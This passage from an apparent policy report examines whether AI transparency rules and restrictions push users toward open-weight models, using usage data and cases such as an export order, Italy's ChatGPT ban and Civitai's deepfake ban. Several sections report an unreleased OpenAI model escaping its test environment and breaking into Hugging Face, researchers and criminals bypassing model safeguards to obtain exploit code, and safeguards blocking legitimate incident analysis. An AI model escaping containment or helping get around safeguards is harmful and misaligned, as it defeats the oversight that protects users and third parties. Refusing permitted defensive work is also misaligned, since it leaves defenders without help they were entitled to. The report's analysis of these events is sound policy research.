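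Even when people who switch to an unwatermarked model do no harm with it, their switching makes the watermark less useful to everyone else. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students write their essays with a watermarked model, and a detector catches 80% of those essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 80 essays correctly and 9 wrongly. If 90 of the 100 students switch to an unwatermarked model, it flags 8 correctly and about 10 wrongly. Most of the flagged essays were then not written with the watermarked model, and a school that keeps trusting the detector does more harm than good.

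### Explanations of decisions

The AI Act's right to an explanation puts a duty on organisations that make decisions about other people. American credit law has worked similarly for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

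The lender must give this notice whichever model it uses. A bank that replaced a commercial scoring system with an open-weight model would still have to give reasons, and might find them harder to extract. A rule of this kind therefore gives a lender more reason to choose a model that it can explain.

Under the AI Act, an organisation can more easily avoid explaining a decision by arguing that the software did not really influence it. A hiring tool that does not profile people can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessor. The provider initially makes this assessment itself, and if it concludes that the tool is not high-risk, a rejected applicant has no right to an explanation under Article 86 unless somebody challenges the classification.

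Employees who use personal chatbot accounts at work can also leave AI-assisted decisions unexplained. If a manager asks a personal chatbot to pick the best five job applications, the employer doesn't explain the AI's role because it doesn't know AI was used. Convenience is at least as plausible a reason for using a personal account as avoiding the duty to explain.

### New York City's hiring law

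The best evidence on what employers do when they can decide for themselves whether a duty applies comes from New York City. The city has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices from 13.

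The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence. An employer whose recruiters see a score next to a CV can decide that the score is just one factor among several, and it does not have to tell anyone about that decision. Outsiders cannot distinguish this employer from one that uses no such tool or one that ignores the law.

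The audits that employers published may make the tools look fairer than they are overall. Nearly all showed impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often, so rates of 40% and 50% give 0.8. An employer with a lower ratio has a reason to reconsider whether the law covers its tool.

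The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years, which is unsurprising, because candidates who receive no notice seldom know there is anything to complain about.

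Neither investigation offers evidence that employers switched to unregulated models. They had little reason to, since declaring a tool out of scope is cheaper and lets them keep it. For duties on deployers, this kind of avoidance is probably a more serious problem than displacement. The same software keeps making the same recommendations, and the people affected get less information.

### The cost of admitting AI use

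*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found in 13 experiments that participants trusted people who disclosed AI use less than those who did not mention it. The people they judged included teachers, job applicants and designers. The effect was weaker among participants who liked technology, but it did not disappear.

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, so people who expect to be caught do better to disclose it. Suppose disclosure lowers a client's trust in a freelancer by 10 points, and exposure lowers it by 25. The freelancer then keeps more trust, on average, by staying quiet as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%.

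A watermark raises that chance. Disclosing AI use is then safer for the freelancer if every good model carries a mark that clients can check, but if an unmarked model is easy to get, the freelancer can switch to it and keep saying nothing. The AI Act often leaves this choice to the freelancer, because its duty to disclose AI-written text covers only certain matters of public interest. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* notes that these do not automatically include ordinary marketing or messages to a single client.

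How clients and teachers react to a mark may therefore affect whether people switch to unmarked models more than the mark itself. Students have little reason to look for an unmarked model if their school allows AI for translation and grammar. But when a school treats every detected mark as proof of cheating, even honest students have a reason to switch, especially those who write in a second language.

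## How capable and widespread open-weight models are

When a user's best alternative to a compliant developer is an open-weight model, how much they lose by switching depends mainly on the capability lag, and they lose less when it is shorter. The capability lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The closed horizon is then 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times the open one. If the best closed model has a 12-hour horizon, the best open one has a horizon of about seven hours. Someone who switches from a closed model to an open one therefore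 loses almost nothing on a half-hour task but a lot on a ten-hour task.

The same lag means a wider capability gap when progress is faster. If the horizon of closed models doubled every three months, a lag of 4.4 months would leave them with nearly 2.8 times the horizon of open models.

### Measuring the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index of test scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. The lag at release is the number of days from when that closed model became available to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

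On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It scored 337, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. This lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open model comes out, and by 3 December it was 93 days. A person choosing a model therefore usually faces a longer lag than the one at release.

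Amazon's Ergo led the American open models with 323 points and was 175 days behind when Amazon released its weights on 1 December. It overtook Meta's Muse Spark Open. In October, Lambert (2026) had called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. The Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba also make strong open models.

Small differences in benchmark scores can change the estimated lag between closed and open-weight models by months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). The lag is five months if measured from Gemini's release and more than eight if measured from GPT-5's. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi, about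 148 to 159, is too wide to show which comparison is right.

### Why the estimates differ

In 2026, several organisations measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate findings for overall capability and cyber skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open models took to match the closed models that began the current period of AI agents.

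| Estimate | What it compares | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Overall capability | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August | Work as an agent | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
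| Epoch AI, October | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Overall capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

CAISI found that open models lag less in cyber skills than overall, while Epoch found that they lag more. Timing may explain part of the difference. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its own result did not predict whether open models would match those jumps. If they had not yet done so, Epoch's later estimate would be expected to show a longer lag, though Epoch also used different tests.

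How far open-weight models trail closed ones also depends on the length of the task. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

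The largest estimates of how far open models lag come from tests with private questions. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on private ones and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Testers also tend to run open models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores.

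CAISI's results show a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 came close to GPT-5.5 on a public mathematics test (98.6% against 100%) but was well behind on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language (41.7% against 78.0%). The gap is smaller in mathematics partly because that test has become too easy to separate good models. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, and CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

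Claims of parity in cyber skills need the same caution. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. Two months later, Epoch estimated that the same model was six to seven months behind. The public version of Fable 5 routes some security questions to an older model, which may have lowered its CyberGym score if the testers used that version.

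Benchmarks can also miss qualities that people notice in daily work. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined tests, but their firm still preferred Fable for its own work.

A reasonable estimate is that open models lag closed ones by three to six months on common tasks and by six to ten months on long or unfamiliar ones. For some dangerous tasks the lag no longer matters, because open models are already good enough. Epoch reported in October that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 per attack, before users received the updates.

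### How released weights spread

A release begins when the developer uploads the weights, usually to Hugging Face, with a licence. Some developers delay this step. Z.ai first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios, but the weights were public later in August.

People start copying an open-weight model as soon as it is released. A company may download the files once and use them on thousands of its own machines, and other sites host copies. These copies remain even if the developer deletes its own page.

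Other people then modify the model, for example by compressing it or training it further to suit a language or profession or to change which requests it refuses. In its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) gives a total of over 170,000 by the end of November, which roughly matches that pace. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026), presumably using a broader definition.

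These totals include copies altered to refuse less but do not count them separately, so they give only an upper limit for that group. CAISI warns that people can remove a model's refusals once they host it themselves, but it tested no altered versions. It is also often unclear who would be responsible for a modified model. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of all downloads are of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear location.

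Next, companies other than the developer offer the model as a paid service. A developer might want this if it lacks the computing capacity to serve all its customers, as Krywko (2026) describes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of capacity. Once the weights were out, other companies could run the model on their own computers.

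Some people run open-weight models on their own machines, where no company sees their requests. If a model proved dangerous, hosting companies could agree to drop it, which would stop many casual users, but anyone who had already downloaded the files could keep using it.

### What the largest models need

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that the largest open models Chinese laboratories released each month from January to July 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the largest needs 2.78 terabytes of memory for its weights alone. That would take 20 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. The best consumer graphics cards hold about 32 gigabytes, enough for a model the size of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B but far too little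 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The lag is longer for people who want to run open-weight models on their own computers. Mozilla finds that the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top model on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the frontier by a year or less.

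| Way of using an open-weight model | Capability given up | Who could see the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Through a hosting company | About three to six months for common tasks | The host |
| On rented data-centre chips | The same, with more work to set up | Normally only the user, though the cloud company knows who pays |
| On a home computer | Up to about a year | Only the user |

Someone who leaves a compliant developer to avoid its records gains little by moving to a host that also keeps records. Running a model on a home computer hides their use much better, but limits them to a weaker model. A skilled user can get both privacy and a capable model by renting chips to run it on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented chips for its tests.

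Hosting companies have addresses, bank accounts and paying customers, so a government can regulate them even when the model's developer is abroad. Developers can also impose conditions on them. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, notes that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement once revenue passes $20 million, and that GLM-5.3's requires a security review above $10 billion. Many such terms have not been tested in court.

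### How much people use them

Downloads are the easiest measure of use to find, but a poor one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. It counts any request for a model's files as a download, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that serves 10,000 employees from one saved copy adds one.

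The download totals also mostly reflect small models. According to 腾讯科技, among Hugging Face downloads where the model's size is known, 83% are of models with under a billion parameters and 1% are of models with over 100 billion. Many of the small models sort or search text and could not plan a cyberattack.

Services that pass requests to many companies' models give a better picture of active use. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on one such service, OpenRouter, in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. 褚 (2026) reports in *海外开源模型重新提速* that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens that month on a similar service run by the cloud company Vercel, up from under 10% in December 2025.

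These shares probably exaggerate the popularity of open models. People choose a gateway partly to compare prices and switch models easily, while hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini without one. The shares also count tokens rather than users, and developers tend to give long, repetitive jobs to the cheapest model. But gateway data excludes models that people run on their own machines.

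Other evidence confirms that open models are heavily used. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August. That was twice the volume OpenAI handled for other companies' software at the end of March.

In a survey by the research firm SlashData for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and 50% used both. So developers who adopt an open model often keep using a closed one.

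### Why organisations choose them

Price is the clearest reason. 凤凰网科技 gives list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. AISI found a wider range in its tests, where a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Many companies are looking for such savings. 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* cites a June 2026 report by the bank UBS that found about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. A common method is to use cheap models for simple tasks and expensive ones for complex reasoning or important code.

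Control is another reason companies choose open models. A company that runs its own copy doesn't have to send its data to anyone, and AISI points out that nobody else can change or retire the model. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made a similar point to reporters about depending on closed services, though Hugging Face benefits when businesses choose open models.

Distrust of American policy gives foreign customers another reason to want their own copy of a model. GovAI's study of delayed releases noted that US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A business in Europe or Asia could reasonably conclude that its access to an American service depends on US government decisions. It is unclear how many have switched for this reason, because the survey figures Mozilla published cover obstacles and reasons for leaving, but not political motives.

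Wanting control overlaps with wanting to avoid records. A law firm that runs a model in its own office to protect client confidentiality is avoiding a log, even if it says its reason is control. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule probably strengthened this motive in the summer of 2026.

In the same survey, 27% of developers named computing costs as a difficulty of open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and 24% named maintenance. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. The work of running an open model therefore seems to deter more people than its capability lag does.

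Compliance concerns discourage moving to open models. Mozilla lists security certificates, support for American health-privacy law and zero data retention among the features closed providers include by default. A hospital or bank that must document its systems may find it easier to buy these features from a compliant developer than to prepare the paperwork for an open model itself.

### Did adoption follow the transparency rules?

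If transparency rules drove people to open-weight models, adoption should have risen faster after the rules took effect, especially where they apply. Three dates seem at first to fit this pattern.

Lambert and Brand find that Chinese open models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, just before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August. This continued a trend that had begun with DeepSeek's releases the previous winter. The figures compare only open models, so they don't show whether people are leaving closed ones.

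New Chinese models are a far more likely cause of the steep rise at Vercel than California's SB 53. The law took effect in January 2026, as the rise began, but it places no requirements on users and also covers large developers of open models. Over the same months, Chinese developers released a series of much better models at low prices, including GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July.

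DeepSeek would probably have overtaken Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter around August 2026 even without new EU rules. It did so on 3 August, one day after the EU's labelling duties began and the Commission gained its power to fine model developers. Google had led for 51 weeks, but DeepSeek's requests had grown 12.6-fold in about a year while Google's had tripled. Generators already on the market also had until December to start marking their output, so users had little to react to in August.

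Western Europe has some of the strictest transparency rules, yet a Mozilla survey found that it and South America are the only regions where more developers use closed models than open ones. Regions differ in many ways besides regulation, and the survey covers only one point in time, but if transparency rules pushed developers toward open models, we would expect the opposite pattern.

None of this rules out displacement among the few people who pose the most risk. If a rule moved 10,000 risky users to open models and each used a million tokens a day, together they would use 10 billion tokens a day. That is 0.025% of what Fireworks alone processes, too little to be visible on a usage chart.

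## What users did when leading models were restricted

The most direct evidence of displacement comes from occasions when people suddenly lost a leading model or found that it would not do their work. The causes were a government order, a national ban, a model's refusals, and a website's decision to delete files. All of these restricted access, which burdens users far more than transparency rules do. The cases show that people switch when they lose access and give some indication of where they go, but they are not evidence that disclosure makes anyone switch.

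### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government issued Anthropic an export-control order on 12 June 2026, three days after the company began offering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days. Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) called the order the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model, rather than chips or model weights.

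The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and says that all of them could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, anyone who wanted help with this task could get equally good help elsewhere, so the advantage *a* in the earlier model was already zero for that task.

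Many commentators expected the order to push customers towards open weights. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought it would increase the scale of Chinese open models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) goes further and calls Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the market's reply to the order. Z.ai did advertise the model as one that nobody could withdraw. But it cannot have trained the model in the few days between the order and the release, so GLM-5.2 would have come out in June anyway.

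That coincidence makes the effect of the order hard to measure. Graylin and Rosenwasser date GLM-5.2 to 13 June, while *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of traffic on the model gateway OpenRouter, dates the announcement to 16 June and the release of the weights to 17 June. Either way, programmers lost the best closed model and gained a much better open one within a week. The table below shows the study's weekly figures. The last column adds up the study's shares for the three American companies.

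| Week in June 2026 | Total tokens | Anthropic | GLM-5.2 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | about 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% | 33.0% |
| 9–15 (launch and suspension) | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% | 32.3% |
| 16–22 (suspended) | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% | 29.7% |
| 23–29 (suspended) | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% | 29.4% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost, but the token counts suggest a smaller effect. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by 0.32 trillion tokens, from 5.95 trillion in the launch week to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. Over the same fortnight, traffic to Z.ai's models, including the older GLM-5.1, rose by about 1.9 trillion tokens. Even if all the traffic Anthropic lost went to Z.ai, it would explain only about a sixth of that increase. GLM probably drew many of its users from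 Chinese rivals, since MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost 4.3 percentage points of share in that fortnight, more than Anthropic's 3.1.

Anthropic also handled more tokens in the last week of June, without Fable 5 (5.63 trillion), than in the first week, before Fable 5 existed (about 4.6 trillion).

The daily figures separate the two events a little better. From Saturday 13 June to Monday 15 June, Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 had no traffic on OpenRouter yet. GLM-5.1 was available, but its traffic fell below its usual 63 billion tokens a day. GLM-5.1's traffic then jumped to 231 billion tokens on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. This is weak evidence because two of the three days were a weekend, but it suggests that people were responding to GLM-5.2 at least as much as to the loss of Fable 5.

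The order also explains little of the leading companies' loss of share, which was already under way. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* cites figures showing that the combined OpenRouter share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% by June. The three companies were already at 33% in the week before Fable 5 came out, so that whole fall apparently came before the order, at about one percentage point a week. Over the next three weeks they lost another 3.6 points, which is only slightly faster.

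Many Fable 5 users stayed with Anthropic and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. The study is based on programmers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which by default records the model that helped write the code. It covers only Claude Code, so it doesn't include people who stopped using the tool. If the paper's title is a fair summary, programmers lose less by using a weaker model than benchmark scores imply. That makes it easier to stay with a developer's second-best model, but it also makes an open-weight model a better substitute.

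Other customers looked to Anthropic's closed rivals. Gordon reports that Japan was considering OpenAI for its cyber defences. But OpenAI soon agreed to let federal officials approve customers for GPT-5.6, so switching to it could still leave a customer subject to restrictions from the same government. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music start-up that had relied on Fable 5, said the episode was pivotal in persuading him that open models deserved more consideration. He was talking about future plans, and a company may take months to rebuild a product around another model, so June's traffic can't rule out a larger, slower shift. Fable 5's launch terms also included Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, so any customers who stayed away after July may have had more than one reason.

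### Refusals in security work

In July, complaints shifted from the government's restrictions to the developers' own. Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff tried to use commercial frontier models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

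Hugging Face's staff tried the hosted models first, at a time when Anthropic kept Fable 5's traffic for 30 days. They were stopped by the refusal rather than the prospect of a record. Yet the company had a reason to avoid providers that keep logs, since it mentioned as another benefit of the open model that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems. This is a single company in an emergency, but few other cases allow a comparison of the two deterrents.

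On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the incident had happened during one of its own model evaluations. According to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. So the intruder was not a criminal who had moved to an unregulated model.

The incident persuaded several people in the industry that safeguards were driving honest customers away. Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of a company that sells security products, argued that each refusal forces an analyst to work manually during an attack without slowing the attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. Andrew Ng, who founded the training company DeepLearning.AI, used the incident to argue for open models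 in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. Clem Delangue, whose company benefits from open models, told Forlini that they let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission".

Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to vet an open model and have it ready before an attack. A security team that follows this advice adds an open model and keeps its closed ones.

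None of these accounts gives the number of security teams that switched. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had climbed the usage charts since its launch in June, but its low price and coding ability attracted people with no interest in security. Some specialists already had other reasons to use open-weight models. Lawfare cites the security researchers Niels Provos and Karsten Nohl as examples of people getting better at using such models to find flaws, even when stronger closed models exist.

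OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives access to verified users. Defenders can return to a closed model once the provider knows who they are. Attackers can't do this without impersonating someone else, so refusals may drive them away from closed models permanently, while defenders leave only temporarily.

The safeguards also became stricter for ordinary programmers. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it added a filter that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so users still get an answer and have less reason to leave than if they were refused.

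### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy is an older case with better measurements. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. Researchers could compare Italian programmers with programmers in countries where ChatGPT stayed available.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) measured the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban on the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It subtracted the change in output elsewhere from the change in Italy over the same hours (a difference-in-differences design). Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

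To explain the quick recovery, the study used other countries' search data to estimate how often Italians would have searched for virtual private networks (VPNs) without the ban. A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country. Actual searches rose well above the estimate on the first working day and fell back over the next three. This is consistent with people looking for a way around the block and stopping once they found one. However, the data measure searches rather than VPN use, and they cover all Italian internet users, most of whom do not write software.

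Later work found smaller or more mixed effects. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that Italian developers' productivity fell 8.7% in the first week of the ban. It looked only at that week because people who evaded the ban would hide its effect. If output had halved for two of five working days and then fully recovered, the weekly loss would have been 20%, so the studies disagree even after allowing for the recovery, perhaps because they measure output differently. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 GitHub users, found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

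The Italians who got around the block went back to OpenAI, which still received their requests, though they appeared to come from elsewhere. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout, so programmers had a lawful substitute. Open-weight models were far weaker in April 2023 than they are now, so a similar ban today would probably send more people to them.

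The Italian case is also the closest of these to a transparency rule. The authority complained, among other things, that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data. OpenAI restored the service after it published more information, offered a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and added an age check. Telling users about their data would have driven hardly anyone away. Users left because of the ban, which OpenAI's failure to tell them had helped cause. A transparency rule can therefore displace users if a regulator enforces it by blocking the service.

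### Which models criminals choose

Evidence about criminals comes mostly from companies that sell protection against them. One of these, the security firm ReliaQuest, published its third annual report on AI in cybercrime in June 2026. *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the report, says that attackers find leading closed models hard to use because refusals interrupt attacks partway through and workarounds are unreliable. Attackers are therefore moving to Qwen, Mistral and Dolphin, open models they can run without restrictions. These models give worse results but are more predictable, and no cloud provider can cut off a session.

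In ReliaQuest's account, attackers moved mainly because of refusals, but the last advantage concerns monitoring, since a provider has to notice misuse before it can interrupt it. The report is some evidence that being visible to a provider deters attackers, though it does not separate this motive from the wish to avoid refusals.

ReliaQuest, which sells AI-based defences, also concludes that organisations with such defences come out ahead. Antipov gives no figure for how many attackers have moved, so the headline, which translates as "Hackers are boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse", goes beyond the evidence in the article.

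Better open models can also draw criminals away from underground services. Analysts who spoke to Axios for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) expected GLM-5.2 to replace some of what hackers were buying from one another, including purpose-built criminal models and stolen access to commercial ones. A criminal who switches from a rented criminal chatbot to GLM-5.2 has moved from one unregulated system to another, and no rule on compliant developers caused the switch.

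The most authoritative finding comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has no product to sell. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its explanation that attackers combine automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other companies' software use a model. The hacking tools were originally built for lawful security testing.

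The NCSC did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access, or whether the attackers had ever used a regulated service openly. Its finding describes which tools some attackers use now. The NCSC lists low cost among the tools' attractions, so attackers may have chosen them for that reason as easily as because of refusals.

The laboratories' own threat reports show that other criminals still use the leading models. The attackers who targeted about 50 organisations, described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, used Claude. OpenAI's October 2025 report described groups that used ChatGPT alongside other companies' models. Keeping records of conversations can encourage lawful customers to divide their use in a similar way. But a laboratory can report only on the people it catches on its own service, and security firms usually find the traces of an attack afterwards,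 often without learning which model the attacker used. Nobody has enough information about both the criminals who stayed and those who left to calculate a leakage rate.

### Resold access

Of the two sources of AI in the NCSC's explanation, resold access leaves investigators far more evidence, because only those requests still pass through a commercial developer's servers. Academic research suggests that such requests are common in the underground market. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 criminal services built on language models and identified eight underlying models. Sellers used both uncensored open models and commercial ones whose safeguards they had bypassed. Some services that advertised themselves as independent criminal AI were therefore passing requests to companies that could detect and stop them. The study predates today's much stronger open models, so the mix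 has probably changed.

The records of a resold account can look odd even if each request seems ordinary. Suppose 40 buyers share an account registered to one small business, and each sends 100 requests a day. The developer receives 4,000 requests a day from that business, perhaps in several languages and at all hours. The developer may not be able to identify the buyers, but it can cut off all 40 by closing the account.

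Microsoft has also used such records to support legal action. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, it accused a group of using access keys stolen from customers to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, and of reselling that access to people who made abusive images. A month later it named four of the people it held responsible. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own hardware, Microsoft would have had no traffic to examine.

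This trail has gaps. Some resellers secretly substitute a cheap open model for the commercial one they advertise, as the reseller that charged GPT-5 prices did, so the commercial developer has no record. If a stolen key belongs to a customer with zero data retention, the developer may discard the content, although the customer may have a copy under the newer designs.

A rule that pushed criminals from their own accounts to resold ones would make them harder to identify but would not hide them completely. More information is lost when they move from resold access to open weights, as the analysts who spoke to Axios expected.

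### Models of real people after Civitai's ban

In image generation, the files themselves moved. Civitai is a website where people share image models and small add-on files that teach a model a particular style or face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women.

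In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, under pressure from its payment processors. Users had warning and began copying the files. In July the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face.

If the two counts are comparable, about one in seven of the models reappeared there. This is only a rough guide to how many survived, because *Deepfakes on Demand* did not count exactly the files that Civitai later removed, and there may be copies on other sites and private computers. Banning models from a website also does not undo the millions of earlier downloads.

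Still, the files went from one well-known company to another that could also remove them. The new copies lacked Civitai's galleries and search pages, which had made it easy for a casual visitor to find a model of a particular person. Some would-be users probably gave up, while those who took part in the copying kept everything. This is the most worrying pattern in the earlier model, in which the most committed users are the most likely to continue. However, Civitai's ban was on the content itself, and a rule that only required labels on the pictures would have given nobody a reason to copy 5,000 files.

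### Acceleration or a step change

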